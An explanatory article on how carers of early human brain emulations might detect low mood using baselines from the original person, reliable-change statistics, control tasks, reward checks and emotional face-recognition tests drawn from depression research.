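# Testing human brain emulations for low mood: face recognition, reward tasks and depression scales

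## Early human emulations and the problem of reading their mood

A whole-brain emulation, or emulation, is a computer model that reproduces a brain's components and their causal interactions closely enough to behave as that brain would. To make a human emulation, its builders would scan the brain of one particular person, the original person, and rebuild it in software. No human emulation exists yet. The first ones may be defective, and a defective emulation could be in a lasting bad state without being able to report it or even notice it.

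Psychologists have tests of mood that do not rely entirely on what the subject reports, and several of them closely resemble tests used on rats and mice. People responsible for an early emulation could try these tests on it. Nearly all the evidence behind the tests comes from biological humans and animals, so any claim about how an emulation would perform is an inference.

### What counts as an emulation, and how far the work has come

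*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as its target by any means, while an emulation produces them by running the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

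A model trained on a melancholy diary would produce melancholy sentences whatever its internal state. But an emulation's gloomy answers would at least come from a copy of the brain mechanisms that produce gloomy answers in people, which is the main reason to think that human mood tests might work on emulations at all.

An early human emulation could qualify as an emulation and still behave very differently from the original brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of the same report, defines the minimum as a model that covers nearly all the neurons, follows an accurate map of the connections between them (a connectome), includes different cell types, treats each neuron as at least a simple spiking unit and runs at the timescale of neuronal firing. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness to the original brain as a separate quantity, to be measured afterwards.

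Building a human brain emulation would take three kinds of work: recording activity in the living brain, mapping its structure, and running a model that fits both. Mapping destroys the brain, because technicians fix it chemically after death, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image them, usually with an electron microscope. By 2025 researchers had complete connectomes for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and for the adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000. In the mouse they had reconstructed one cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The largest human sample was also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, which has about 86 billion neurons in total. Proofreaders had fully checked only 104 of the sample's roughly 16,000 neurons.

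Computing power is a smaller obstacle than data. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model would need around 10¹⁹ operations per second and one to three petabytes of memory. Teams have already run networks approaching that size on supercomputers to test feasibility, but those networks used simplified neurons and did not copy any person's wiring.

Most brain emulation news in 2026 has concerned flies. In March the company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly brain walking and grooming in a virtual body, though it cannot form memories, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). In September the release of a connectome for a male fly's whole central nervous system prompted many amateur demonstrations. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, replied that nobody has uploaded even a fly. A connectome gives the number of synapses between two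 neurons, but modellers must guess or fit the strength of each synapse, its signal delay and the neurons' electrical properties.

The largest recent announcement about humans concerns Stanford University's Digital Brain Project, which began in November. The project will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging, collected from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Imaging of this kind cannot resolve single neurons, and a model that learns to predict it would be a simulation in the sense above rather than an emulation, although the press calls it a digital twin.

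Two of these gaps directly affect mood testing. An emulation that could not form memories could not take tests that depend on learning during the session, including several of the best ones. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models still largely omit neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling by which substances such as dopamine and serotonin adjust whole circuits. Many drugs for depression act on these systems.

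### Why an early emulation might be in low mood

Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023), in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, a philosopher and a psychiatrist writing together, give the most direct argument. It has three premises:

1. Whatever the mind does is the work of the brain.
2. Human brains are prone to mental disorder.
3. An emulation, by definition, does everything that the brain it copies can do.

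An emulation should have the same propensity for mental disorder as the brain it copies, and these disorders are common. In 2020, 21% of adults in the United States experienced mental illness.

The reasoning is valid, but it supports only a propensity, not a disorder. If the original person was well, the argument gives reason to expect that the emulation would be about as vulnerable as that person was, but no reason to expect low mood on the day it first runs. The third premise also describes a perfect functional copy, which an early emulation would almost certainly not be.

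Krzanowski and Krzanowski mention their second source of disorder only briefly, but it matters more for early emulations. Like other artefacts, emulations have flaws, and some of those flaws might amount to mental disorders. They also set aside a third case, in which the scanned brain was already disordered, because the copy would obviously be disordered too. That case may be common. Since scanning destroys the brain, the first volunteers could well be people who are seriously ill or close to death, and some of them will have been depressed.

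Errors in emulating neuromodulation could affect an emulation's mood. *A Review of Translational Behavioral Assays in Depression Research* (Sabherwal, Peña and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which rats can press a lever five times for food they prefer or eat freely available chow. Healthy rats mostly press the lever. Rats given tetrabenazine, a drug that depletes dopamine and related transmitters, press less and eat more chow. An emulation with its dopamine signalling set too low might likewise stop working for things the original person enjoyed. This is a guess based on rats, and making less effort is not the same as feeling low. There is also no general reason to expect faults in an emulation to lower its mood rather than raise it, flatten it or make it swing.

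Anders Sandberg, a philosopher with a background in computational neuroscience, surveyed the moral questions in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014). He told a reporter for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that flawed early scans could lead to "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of". He thought switching them off might be wrong, and was unsure whether researchers could store them and try to make a better version. In Gizmodo, he said that some emulations might have lives not worth experiencing or be unable to express their wishes.

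Sandberg also suggested to Live Science that a human emulation might help settle whether software can suffer, since people could ask it whether it felt conscious or was in pain. Asking works only if the emulation can understand the question, judge its own state and put the answer into words. The damaged emulations he worried about might fail at any of these steps.

### When the emulation cannot say, or does not know

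The faults that might lower an emulation's mood could also impair its language, its insight (the ability to notice and judge one's own condition correctly) or both. Language and insight depend on many brain regions working together, and a scanning error or a badly fitted parameter may affect those regions as well as the ones that govern mood.

An emulation with impaired language but intact insight might be miserable and know it, yet answer "yes" whether a carer asks if it is sad or if it is happy. One with impaired insight but fluent language might report that it feels fine, even though it has stopped playing the music the original person loved and turns away every visitor. If both were impaired, the emulation's words would be hard to interpret, and even a clear sentence would be doubtful evidence of its mood.

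Researchers could also mistake an ordinary mood for a low one. An emulation with damaged language might repeat "I'm so sad" as a stuck phrase while its mood was ordinary. Researchers therefore need other evidence alongside self-report, meaning whatever the subject says or signals about its own state.

### Terms for mood and for measurement

Low mood here means a lasting negative emotional state, such as a month without joy, rather than a brief reaction to one event, such as being upset for an hour after bad news. It is narrower than clinical depression, a diagnosis that also covers sleep, appetite, energy, concentration, guilt and thoughts of suicide.

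Anhedonia is reduced pleasure in, or response to, things that are normally rewarding. It is one of the two core symptoms used to diagnose major depression, as Gencturk and Unal explain in *Rodent tests of depression and anxiety* (2024). They distinguish a loss of liking, such as enjoying a meal less while eating it, from a loss of wanting, such as no longer bothering to get the meal. Tests often detect only one of the two.

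Affective bias is a negative or positive shift in perception, memory or judgement that goes with mood. A person in low mood may mistake a neutral face for a sad one, or remember the one criticism in a friendly conversation. Most of the behavioural tests measure this kind of bias or signs of anhedonia.

Discriminability is how well a subject tells two stimuli apart, and response bias is a preference for one answer regardless of which stimulus appeared. If a man sees fifty sad faces and fifty neutral ones and calls them all "sad", he gets every sad face right but shows no ability to tell the two kinds apart. Tests of a damaged emulation must separate discriminability from bias, because poor vision would lower discriminability, while low mood would more plausibly show up as bias.

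Effect size (*d*) expresses the difference between two group averages in units of the spread within the groups:

*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

If healthy people average 20 points on a test, depressed people average 15 and the standard deviation in each group is 10, the effect size *d* is 0.5. A difference of that size is respectable in research but a weak guide to individuals. If scores are bell-shaped, a randomly chosen depressed person would score below a randomly chosen healthy one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This limit applies to testing an emulation, which is a single individual.

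Test-retest reliability measures how closely people's scores on the same test agree across two occasions, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If ten people take a test twice, two weeks apart, and their first ranking is unrelated to their second, reliability is near 0. A carer could learn very little from a single score on such a test, even if the averages of large groups differed consistently.

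### Animal assays and their human counterparts

Researchers who study mood in rats and mice rely on behavioural tests because the animals cannot describe how they feel. These tests are relevant to early human emulations, which may also be unable to report their mood, or may report it unreliably. A test is more useful if it has a human version, because an emulation of a human brain should be compared with humans wherever possible.

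| Animal assay | What the animal does | Nearest human version |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous-cue test | Responds to a tone halfway between a "good" tone and a "bad" one | Nearly the same, with money or an unpleasant noise at stake |
| Affective bias test | Chooses between two digging materials, having found food in each while in a different state | A loose relative: responding to happy or sad words |
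| Probabilistic reward task | Tells two similar stimuli apart when one pays off more often | Nearly the same, usually for money |
| Sucrose preference test | Drinks from a bottle of sugar water or a bottle of plain water | No direct version; people taste and rate sugar solutions |
| Forced swim test | Struggles or floats in a cylinder of water | None |

The forced swim test has no human version, for good reason, and the loss may be small. Gencturk and Unal review evidence that floating, which experimenters have long read as a sign of despair, may be a learned way of saving energy. In one two-hour trial, the rats that floated stayed afloat, and those that had struggled most in the first fifteen minutes were more likely to sink. It is less clear whether the sucrose preference test has a human version. Nobody measures how much patients drink from two bottles, though several teams have asked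 depressed people to taste and judge sugar solutions. The affective bias tests for humans and rats share a name, but the human test involves reading, while the rat test involves remembering where food was.

The broadest recent survey of such pairs is the one by Sabherwal and colleagues. They searched two databases in February 2025 for work on depression-related behaviour in both rodents and humans, and found 9,680 records. After removing duplicates they screened 5,593, read 86 papers in full and kept 62 (their discussion section gives 44). From these they drew ten tasks with comparable human and rodent forms:

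- judging ambiguous cues
- sustained attention
- the probabilistic reward task
- probabilistic reversal learning, in which the better option switches without warning
- physical effort for reward
- memory for which pattern appeared where
- mental effort for reward
- switching between hidden sorting rules
- sweet taste
- affective bias

They rate the reward task and the sweet taste test as the best matched across species. They did not formally assess study quality, so a task's inclusion shows that it exists in human and rodent forms but is little evidence of how well it detects low mood. The inclusion rules also required a rodent version, and emotional face recognition, one of the most widely used human tests, is not among the ten tasks listed.

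Scores from different kinds of subject may not be comparable, even when the test procedures closely match. In reversal learning, experimenters count how often a subject abandons the correct option after an unlucky loss. Sabherwal and colleagues give figures of about 10% for healthy people, 30% for people with depression and 50 to 60% for ordinary rats. Judged by the human figures, a healthy rat would seem more depressed than a depressed patient. A human emulation should score much closer to the human range than a rat does, but a fault in its senses or a reward it cared little about could shift its score just as far for reasons unrelated to mood.

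## Before testing: a baseline, working senses and a usable reward

Before carers treat a poor test score as a sign of low mood, they need to know how the original person used to score, whether the emulation can see and respond properly, and whether it wants the reward on offer.

### A baseline from the original person

The most useful comparison for an emulation is the person it copies. Since scanning destroys the brain, that person would have to take the tests beforehand.

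Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose something similar to check the quality of the copy. They define fidelity as how closely the emulation's characteristics match the real person's, and would measure it by comparing their score profiles on a battery of standard tests. The aim is a match rather than a high score, so if the person had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too.

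A baseline can only show whether mood has changed. If the original person was already depressed, a faithful copy's mood scores would match the baseline, so carers also need norms from the general population to judge whether mood was low to begin with.

Linssen and Koene discuss mainly cognitive tests, such as mazes, mental rotation, memory for sequences of letters, and naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. They also mention tests of social understanding and personal memories, and a questionnaire on mystical experiences, but nothing designed to detect low mood. Adding mood tests would therefore extend their proposal. Linssen and Koene note that no agreed battery of tests exists, and that even a comprehensive one would be necessary but not sufficient for judging fidelity.

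Linssen and Koene also warn that uploading may itself change someone. A person who no longer has a biological body could reasonably develop a different personality and different needs, desires and goals. Linssen and Koene see this as a reason to give the first battery of tests right after the upload, before such changes build up and obscure any copying faults.

That timing suits tests of memory or reasoning better than tests of mood, because distress on the first day might be a brief reaction rather than low mood. An engineer measuring fidelity would treat misery about having been uploaded as a source of error, but a carer would want the tests to detect it. It would make sense to run the whole battery on the first day and repeat the mood tests over the following weeks.

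The original person should take the tests several times, because people improve with practice. The closest human parallel to a scan is major surgery, with tests before and after. Marley, Sinnott and colleagues (2017), in *Failure to account for practice effects leads to clinical misinterpretation*, tested 15 men the day before and the day after an operation to clear a narrowed artery in the neck. Their average on a word-learning test rose from 37 to 44, so they seemed to have improved. But 13 men of similar age who had no operation took the same test four times, two days apart, and averaged 46, 61, 65 and 67. Scores on this test and several others levelled off only at the third session. After a correction for practice, the patients' average after surgery was 26, well below the 37 they had scored before it.

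The correction was too strong. The comparison group had improved by 42% on average, so Marley and colleagues multiplied each patient's second score by 0.58. A man who improved by exactly 42%, from 100 to 142, would end up with 82 instead of 100. Dividing by 1.42 is fairer and gives the patients an average of 31. That is still below 37, so the surgery seems to have done some harm that practice had hidden.

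Three sessions may not be enough for every test. Schurr, Reznik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*, gave 90 people seven tasks and a mood survey each week for twelve weeks. In one task, participants learned when to press a key and when to hold back, and their accuracy rose over the twelve weeks. They also seemed to make fewer random responses when they felt better, though the evidence was weaker. A baseline from a single bad week could therefore mislead in either direction, so the original person should record their mood at every session.

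Bartels, Wegrzyn and colleagues (2010), in *Practice effects in healthy adults*, tested 36 healthy adults seven times in a year: at the start, at two to three, six and nine weeks, and at three, six and twelve months. This schedule could serve as a model. Someone close to death may not have a year, but could still fit in several sessions over a few weeks.

A good emulation should inherit the benefit of this practice along with the person's other memories. Testers should therefore compare its first score with the person's last few scores, not the first. If the scan has damaged memory, the emulation may perform like a beginner, and carers could mistake the effect of lost practice for a change in mood.

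If the original person died untested, carers could compare the emulation only with population averages, so they could not tell new gloom from a lifelong tendency to expect the worst. They might be able to estimate the person's general ability. Gray, Moot and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of age on emotion processing in individuals with mood disorders*, estimated patients' intelligence before their illness by asking them to read aloud 50 increasingly difficult words. An emulation with intact speech could take that test, but the result would not show the person's usual mood. For that, carers would have to rely on letters, medical records and the memories of people who knew the person.

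### How far a score must move

Even with a good baseline, some difference between two scores is inevitable. Blampied's *Reliable change and the reliable change index* explains the standard way to decide whether one person's change is larger than measurement error would produce. Jacobson and colleagues introduced this method in 1984 for patients in psychotherapy. It requires the standard deviation (SD) and test-retest reliability (*r*) of scores from a suitable group of people.

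The first step is to find the typical error in a single score:

standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − *r*)

A change involves two scores, each with its own error, so the typical error in the difference is larger:

standard error of the difference = SD × √(2(1 − *r*))

If errors follow a bell curve, 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of zero. A change therefore counts as reliable only if it exceeds

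1.96 × SD × √(2(1 − *r*))

*Test-Retest Reliability of Two Computationally-Characterised Affective Bias Tasks* (Pike, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports *r* = 0.48 for a test of ambiguous cues. With that value, 2(1 − *r*) is 1.04, its square root is 1.02, and the threshold is about 2.0 SD. With *r* = 0.90, the threshold falls to about 0.88 SD.

Some face recognition scores lie between these two. *Psychometric Properties and Validation of the EMOTICOM Test Battery* gives retest figures for 49 healthy Danes, which make it possible to compare the thresholds:

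| Score | Reliability (*r*) | Smallest reliable change |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous cues | 0.48 | 2.0 SD |
| Recognising sad faces | 0.67 | 1.6 SD |
| Recognising happy faces | 0.83 | 1.1 SD |
| A highly reliable test | 0.90 | 0.88 SD |

In the data from *Psychometric Properties and Validation of the EMOTICOM Test Battery*, people recognised on average about 85% of sad faces at the first session (standard deviation 13 percentage points). If the original person scored 85%, their emulation's score would have to fall to about 64% before the drop counted as reliable.

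A single baseline session can be almost useless if the test's reliability is low. Without a baseline, a carer could flag any score more than 1.96 SD from the population average as unusual, since about 95% of people score within that range. If the carer instead subtracts one baseline score, and reliability is *r* = 0.48, the score must change by 2.0 SD to be flagged, which is no improvement. The two methods break even at *r* = 0.50, and below that the error in the two scores outweighs the benefit of knowing the person's earlier score.

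The remedy is to average several sessions. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of *k* sessions from the reliability of one:

*r* of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

For four sessions at *r* = 0.48, this gives a reliability of 1.92 / 2.44, or about 0.79. Reaching 0.90 would take ten sessions. Averaging four sessions halves the error, so if both the original person and the emulation complete four, the smallest reliable change drops from 2.0 to 1.0 SD (of single-session scores). If the original completes four and the emulation only one, the threshold is still about 1.6 SD. Even 1.0 SD is twice the effect size of 0.5 that counts as respectable in research, so a real but moderate fall in mood could easily go unnoticed.

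Adding more trials to a single session is a poor substitute for testing on several days. In *The Ambiguous Cue Task*, scores from different halves of the same session had a reliability of 0.91 to 0.96, which rose with the number of trials. Scores taken two weeks apart correlated at only 0.61 to 0.69. More trials reduce the noise within a session, but they cannot average out differences between days.

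Experts disagree about which kind of reliability belongs in the formula. *Reliable and Clinically Significant Change (RCSC)* recommends internal consistency, meaning agreement among the parts of a single test, because test-retest figures also include real changes in whatever the test measures. Blampied considers the question unresolved and cites a recent critique in favour of using only test-retest figures. The test-retest figure seems better for an emulation, because people's moods vary from week to week and carers want to know whether the emulation has changed by more than this usual variation.

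Both formulas rest on assumptions that may not hold for an emulation. The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that sessions are interchangeable, which is false while practice is still raising scores. The SD and reliability would also come from biological humans, since no group of emulations exists, and Blampied stresses that measurement error depends on the sample and the setting. If the original person completed many sessions, testers could check the borrowed figures against the spread of that person's scores.

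The choice of 1.96 is a convention too. It gives a false alarm in 5% of cases where nothing has changed. Some neuropsychologists use 1.645, which gives one in 10%. Carers who think it worse to miss an unhappy emulation than to investigate a contented one might prefer the lower cut-off. But even with the stricter cut-off, carers who compare twenty scores should expect about one false alarm if the emulation is exactly like the original.

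### Control tasks without emotional content

Even a reliable change in test scores can have causes other than low mood. An emulation with blurred vision would misread sad faces, and one with slow hands might miss the time limit. Carers can check for such faults with control tasks that need the same sight, movement, attention and rule learning as the mood tests but have no emotional content.

The simplest check is the Motor Screening Test from CANTAB, a widely used set of touchscreen tests. Crosses appear at different places on the screen, and the person touches each one as soon as it appears. The computer records how long each touch takes and how far it lands from the centre of the cross. *Cognitive impact after short-term exposure to different proton pump inhibitors* describes the test as a screen for problems with vision, movement and comprehension before the main tests. Gray and colleagues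 ran it alongside a face emotion task and tests of verbal and spatial memory. An emulation would need a simulated hand or some other way to point, and the original person should ideally practise with the same controls.

Touching crosses does not show that the emulation can see faces. A closer control asks two different questions about the same photographs. In *Neuroanatomical Correlates of Recognizing Face Expressions in Mild Stages of Alzheimer's Disease*, patients and healthy people named either the gender or the emotion of a face. The patients did about as well as the healthy people on gender (74% correct versus 79%) but worse on emotion (57% versus 69%). Poor eyesight alone would probably have lowered both scores.

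That result also shows that passing a control task proves little. The patients had early Alzheimer's disease, and they were worse at recognising happiness as well as anger, fear and disgust. A fault in the circuits for reading expressions could give an emulation the same pattern whatever its mood. Naming an emotion may also be harder than naming a gender, in which case a mild general impairment would show up first in the emotion task.

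Carers could check attention with a continuous performance test. In a version that Sabherwal and colleagues describe, letters flash on a screen for 85 milliseconds each, and the person presses the space bar only when a K follows an A. For rule learning, carers could use another CANTAB test, described in *The Relationship between Sleep and Cognitive Performance in Autism Spectrum Disorder (ASD)*. The person sees two coloured shapes and learns from feedback which one is correct. After six correct answers the shapes or the rule changes, and white lines later appear with the shapes as a distraction. An emulation that failed this test would probably also fail any mood test that required learning what each cue meant.

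Some mood tests include their own control. In *Ambiguity Processing Bias Induced by Depressed Mood Is Associated with Diminished Pleasantness*, people learned that one tone signalled a reward and another a punishment. Those in low mood judged these two tones as everyone else did and differed only on tones in between. An emulation that confused the two learned tones would have a problem with hearing, memory or learning, and its answers to the in-between tones would be weak evidence about its mood.

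Low mood can also affect control tasks. Sabherwal and colleagues describe a card-sorting study in which everyone in the healthy group worked out all six hidden rules, compared with 82% of those in low mood. In the letter test, depressed patients were as accurate as healthy people, but their reaction times varied more. An emulation with a poor control score could therefore still have low mood, but carers should look for a fault before interpreting the mood test.

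Emulations can also have faults that no human patient has. Linssen and Koene point out that an emulation could run faster or slower than real time. A face that a human sees for half a second must then appear for half a second of the emulation's own time. The software advances the brain model in small time steps, and steps that are too long can make neurons fire together artificially. Operators could check for this by repeating the control tasks with shorter steps. If the scores changed much, the computation would be at least partly at fault.

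### Finding a reward that works

Several mood tests measure how strongly a reward influences behaviour, so they need something the subject wants. Human experiments mostly use money, points or symbols, while rodents get sugar or other food. Sabherwal and colleagues list this difference as one limitation of comparing species. Finding a suitable reward may be harder with an emulation, since nobody knows what it would want.

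Money might work as a reward if the emulation could spend it on something, such as music or time with visitors. But someone who no longer needs food or housing may care less about money, which is the kind of change in desires that Linssen and Koene predict. Points are easier to deliver, but they only work if the emulation wants to do well. Praise from a trusted person might matter more, but the emulation would have to understand speech or expressions, and praise is hard to give in equal amounts.

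Even healthy humans may not take a nominal reward seriously. Pike and colleagues showed participants messages such as "win $4" but paid everyone the same hourly rate, and they acknowledge that this may have encouraged careless answers. The baseline tests should offer the original person rewards that the emulation can also receive, and the results should have real consequences for both.

One reason to use simulated taste as a reward is that enjoyment of sweetness may survive depression. The review *Sucrose Preference Test as a Measure of Anhedonic Behavior* reports that depressed patients showed no disturbance in their preference for sugar solution, and tended to rate strong solutions as more pleasant than healthy people did. If that is right, an emulation in low mood should still respond to sweetness, and a complete lack of response would suggest a fault in its taste or reward circuits.

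*Taste dysfunction as a predictor of depression in schizophrenia* pooled four studies with 222 participants and found that depressed people rated sugar solutions 0.53 standard deviations less pleasant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.11 lower to 0.05 higher, so the true difference could be large or absent, and results varied widely between the studies. Simulating taste would also require a working model of the pathways from the tongue, which an early emulation might lack.

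Whatever the reward, carers should check that it changes the emulation's behaviour. They could offer two clearly different buttons, only one of which delivers the reward. An emulation that chose at random would press the rewarded button 15 or more times out of 20 only about 2% of the time. The carers would then switch the reward to the other button, to check that the emulation was following the reward rather than favouring one button.

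Carers could also check whether the emulation works harder for a larger reward. In a human test that Sabherwal and colleagues describe, people choose between 30 quick button presses for $1 and 100 presses with the little finger for up to $4.30. A simulated finger may not tire, so carers could use a task that the emulation does find tiring. They could then compare its choices with those of the original person.

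An emulation that fails this check by ignoring points may have anhedonia (a reduced response to reward) or may just find points boring. Carers should try several kinds of reward, starting with those that worked for the original person. If the emulation responds to music but not to points, they can run the reward tests with music. If it responds to nothing, those tests cannot distinguish severe anhedonia from a broken reward system, and carers should treat the results as missing.

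## Recognising emotional faces

In the facial expression recognition task, people look at photographs of faces and choose a word for the emotion each one shows. The task does not rely on people reporting how they feel. The emulation would need to see the photographs and choose among a few labels.

### How the task works

To make the photographs, researchers blend an actor's neutral face with the same actor's full expression. A 10% sad face looks almost neutral, and a 100% sad face is the full expression. Sarrazin, Suen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive bias in brain and behaviour*, describe a standard version. Each trial has three steps:

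1. A face appears on the screen for 500 milliseconds.
2. The person presses one of seven keys as quickly and accurately as possible: happy, surprised, angry, fearful, sad, disgusted or neutral.
3. The computer records the answer and the response time.

The test has 250 trials. Four actors each show six emotions at ten intensities, which makes 240 faces, and the other ten faces are neutral.

Other versions use fewer emotions or shorter displays. In the Danish study of the EMOTICOM tests, faces appeared for 250 milliseconds and people chose among four emotions. In a companion task, a face's expression slowly grew stronger, and people pressed a key when they could detect an emotion. They detected happiness earlier than sadness.

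Faint expressions matter most, because strong ones can be too easy to recognise. In *Psychometric Properties and Validation of the EMOTICOM Test Battery*, 19% of healthy people named every happy face correctly. Someone with a perfect score has no room to improve, and a small loss of ability might not lower the score.

### Scoring the answers

The simplest score is accuracy, the percentage of faces of each emotion that the person names correctly. Testers can also find the lowest intensity at which the person is right at least half the time. If the original person recognised happiness at 30% intensity and the emulation needs 60%, the emulation is missing mild smiles.

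Accuracy can mislead when a subject favours one answer. The table below gives invented results for three subjects who each see the 250 faces, 40 of them sad.

| Subject | Sad faces called "sad" | All faces called "sad" | Accuracy on sad faces | "Sad" answers that are right | Unbiased hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 32 | 40 | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Leans towards "sad" | 36 | 72 | 90% | 50% | 45% |
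| Always answers "sad" | 40 | 250 | 100% | 16% | 16% |

By accuracy alone, the subject who always answers "sad" looks best. The unbiased hit rate, which Sarrazin and colleagues use, corrects this:

unbiased hit rate = accuracy for the emotion × share of that label's uses that are right

It ranks the careful subject first, but it still gives 16% to the third subject, who shows no ability at all. The rate expected by chance is the share of faces that are sad multiplied by the share of answers that are "sad". For the third subject that is 16% × 100%, or 16%, the same as the subject's score. For someone who pressed the seven keys at random it would be about 2%. Testers should therefore compare each subject's rate with the chance rate for that subject's own mix of answers.

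Another approach gives discriminability and response bias a number each. Let *y* be the proportion of sad faces that the person calls "sad", and *x* the proportion of other faces that the person calls "sad". Ramli, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Negative bias in encoding and recall memory in depressed patients*, use these formulas:

discriminability = 0.5 + (*y* − *x*)(1 + *y* − *x*) / (4*y*(1 − *x*))

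bias = (*y*(1 − *y*) − *x*(1 − *x*)) / (*y*(1 − *y*) + *x*(1 − *x*))

A discriminability of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A negative bias means the person says "sad" readily, and a positive bias means they are reluctant to say it. Suppose one woman calls 90% of sad faces and 30% of other faces "sad", while another calls 70% and 10% "sad". Both have a discriminability of 0.88, so they distinguish sad faces from others equally well, but their biases are −0.4 and +0.4 because the first woman says "sad" more readily.

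Sarrazin and colleagues also count errors. They divide the number of wrong positive answers (happy or surprised) by the number of wrong negative ones, then take the logarithm. With 30 wrong positive answers and 60 wrong negative ones, the score is −0.69. With 40 and 50, it rises to −0.22. Because there are four negative labels and only two positive ones, zero is not a neutral point, so the score is most useful for comparing a person with their own baseline.

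All these scores need a right answer for each face. Jennings, Boateng and colleagues point out in *Objective and subjective emotional face classification in non-clinical depression* that the way these answers are set is circular. Researchers choose the photographs and a panel of viewers validates them, so a "correct" answer is one that agrees with the panel. For an emulation, agreement with the original person's answers may be a better standard.

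### What depressed people do differently

Early estimates suggested that depressed people were clearly worse at recognising emotion. *Impaired Attribution of Emotion to Facial Expressions in Anxiety and Major Depression*, a 2010 meta-analysis, pooled eight studies and found an effect size of *d* = −0.58. The estimate shrank as more studies appeared. In *Meta-analysis of emotion recognition deficits in major depressive disorder*, Dalili, Penton-Voak and colleagues (2014) combined 22 studies and found an effect of −0.16 (95% confidence interval −0.25 to −0.07). When they adjusted for negative results that may have gone unpublished, the effect fell to −0.08 and the interval included zero.

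Even with an effect size of −0.16, a randomly chosen depressed person would do worse than a randomly chosen healthy one only about 55% of the time. Dalili and colleagues calculate that a study would need about 615 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The median study had 21 patients and 25 controls.

The average deficit may understate the deficit in people with severe depression. Jennings and colleagues cite a later meta-analysis of 23 studies, with 516 depressed people and 614 controls, in which depression severity was a key influence on the size of the deficit.

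The meta-analysis by Dalili and colleagues found that people with depression were less accurate at recognising anger, disgust, fear, happiness and surprise (effects from −0.17 to −0.42), but not clearly less accurate for sadness (−0.09). A bias towards answering "sad" could produce this pattern, because it would protect accuracy on sad faces while lowering it on the rest. The studies did not report response bias systematically, so the meta-analysis cannot show whether this explanation is correct.

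Some individual studies did measure bias. Surguladze, Young and colleagues (2004), in *Recognition accuracy and response bias to happy and sad facial expressions*, showed patients and healthy volunteers 100 faces with neutral, happy or sad expressions of varying strength, for 0.1 or 2 seconds. The patients were slightly worse at telling the expressions apart, but the main difference was that they were reluctant to call mildly happy faces happy.

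Depressed people seem to have less trouble recognising obvious smiles than other expressions. Jennings and colleagues compared 46 people who scored very high on a depression questionnaire with 50 who scored almost zero. The groups were equally good at naming full-strength happy faces (*d* = 0.07), but the depressed group was worse at naming angry, sad and neutral ones (*d* = 0.42 to 0.50). In *Confusion Effects of Facial Expression Recognition in Patients With Major Depressive Disorder* (Mo, Gu and colleagues, 2021), patients chose between two emotions for each face and showed a deficit for every basic emotion except happiness.

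Jennings and colleagues then asked participants to rate other faces by clicking on a line from negative to positive. The depressed group rated amused, joking, flirtatious, relaxed and contented faces as less positive (*d* = 0.44 to 0.69). They could name a happy face, but they saw less happiness in it or at least rated it lower.

The bias may also outlast the low mood. *Stable expression recognition abnormalities in unipolar depression* (Milders, Bell and colleagues, 2010) tested patients three times over six months. The patients were more accurate than healthy people on sad faces and also more inclined to answer "sad". Their depression scores fell significantly during the study, but the bias stayed the same and was unrelated to how ill they were. It might therefore indicate vulnerability to depression rather than current mood. If the original person had recovered from depression, a contented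 emulation could inherit the bias, and only a baseline would reveal this.

A face test could also miss depression. Ramli and colleagues tested 54 patients who were still depressed despite taking antidepressants, and 45 healthy people. The groups did not differ in accuracy, speed, errors, discriminability or bias on the face task. A study of this size would probably miss a small difference, but the result suggests that a medicated person can be severely depressed and still read faces normally. The patients did recall fewer positive words about themselves than the healthy people (4.7 against 5.8).

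A poor score is also not specific to depression. *Facial emotion recognition deficits in bipolar disorder*, a meta-analysis of 100 studies, found a larger drop in accuracy in bipolar disorder (−0.47) than Dalili and colleagues found in depression. In *Emotion recognition in generalized anxiety disorder, panic disorder, body dysmorphic disorder*, Wheeler and Steinman (2025) reviewed 15 studies of anxiety and related disorders. They found a trend towards poorer recognition of sadness and a tendency to see anger in other expressions.

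The scores also vary between sessions. In the Danish data, test-retest reliability was lower for angry (0.60) and fearful (0.50) faces than for the happy and sad faces in the earlier table. In *EMOTICOM*, Bland, Roiser and colleagues (2016) retested 42 people and found a reliability of 0.86 for a measure of bias on faces, but the gap between sessions was only five to ten days, compared with three to five weeks in the Danish data. In *Test battery for measuring the perception and recognition of facial expressions*, Wilhelm, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2014) gave 16 face tasks to 269 adults and found that scores for single emotions were less reliable than scores that combined them.

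These figures are discouraging for testing a single subject, because the smallest reliable change in the score for sad faces (1.6 standard deviations) is ten times the average difference between depressed and healthy people. A carer would do better to use a bias score averaged over several sessions.

### Antidepressants change face recognition early

Antidepressants usually take weeks to improve mood, but the Oxford researcher Catherine Harmer and her colleagues found that the drugs can change emotional judgements much sooner. Robinson (2018) summarises the work in *Translational new approaches for investigating mood disorders in rodents*. Healthy volunteers and patients took citalopram, which acts on serotonin, or reboxetine, which acts on noradrenaline. After brief treatment, they interpreted emotional material more positively but did not report feeling better.

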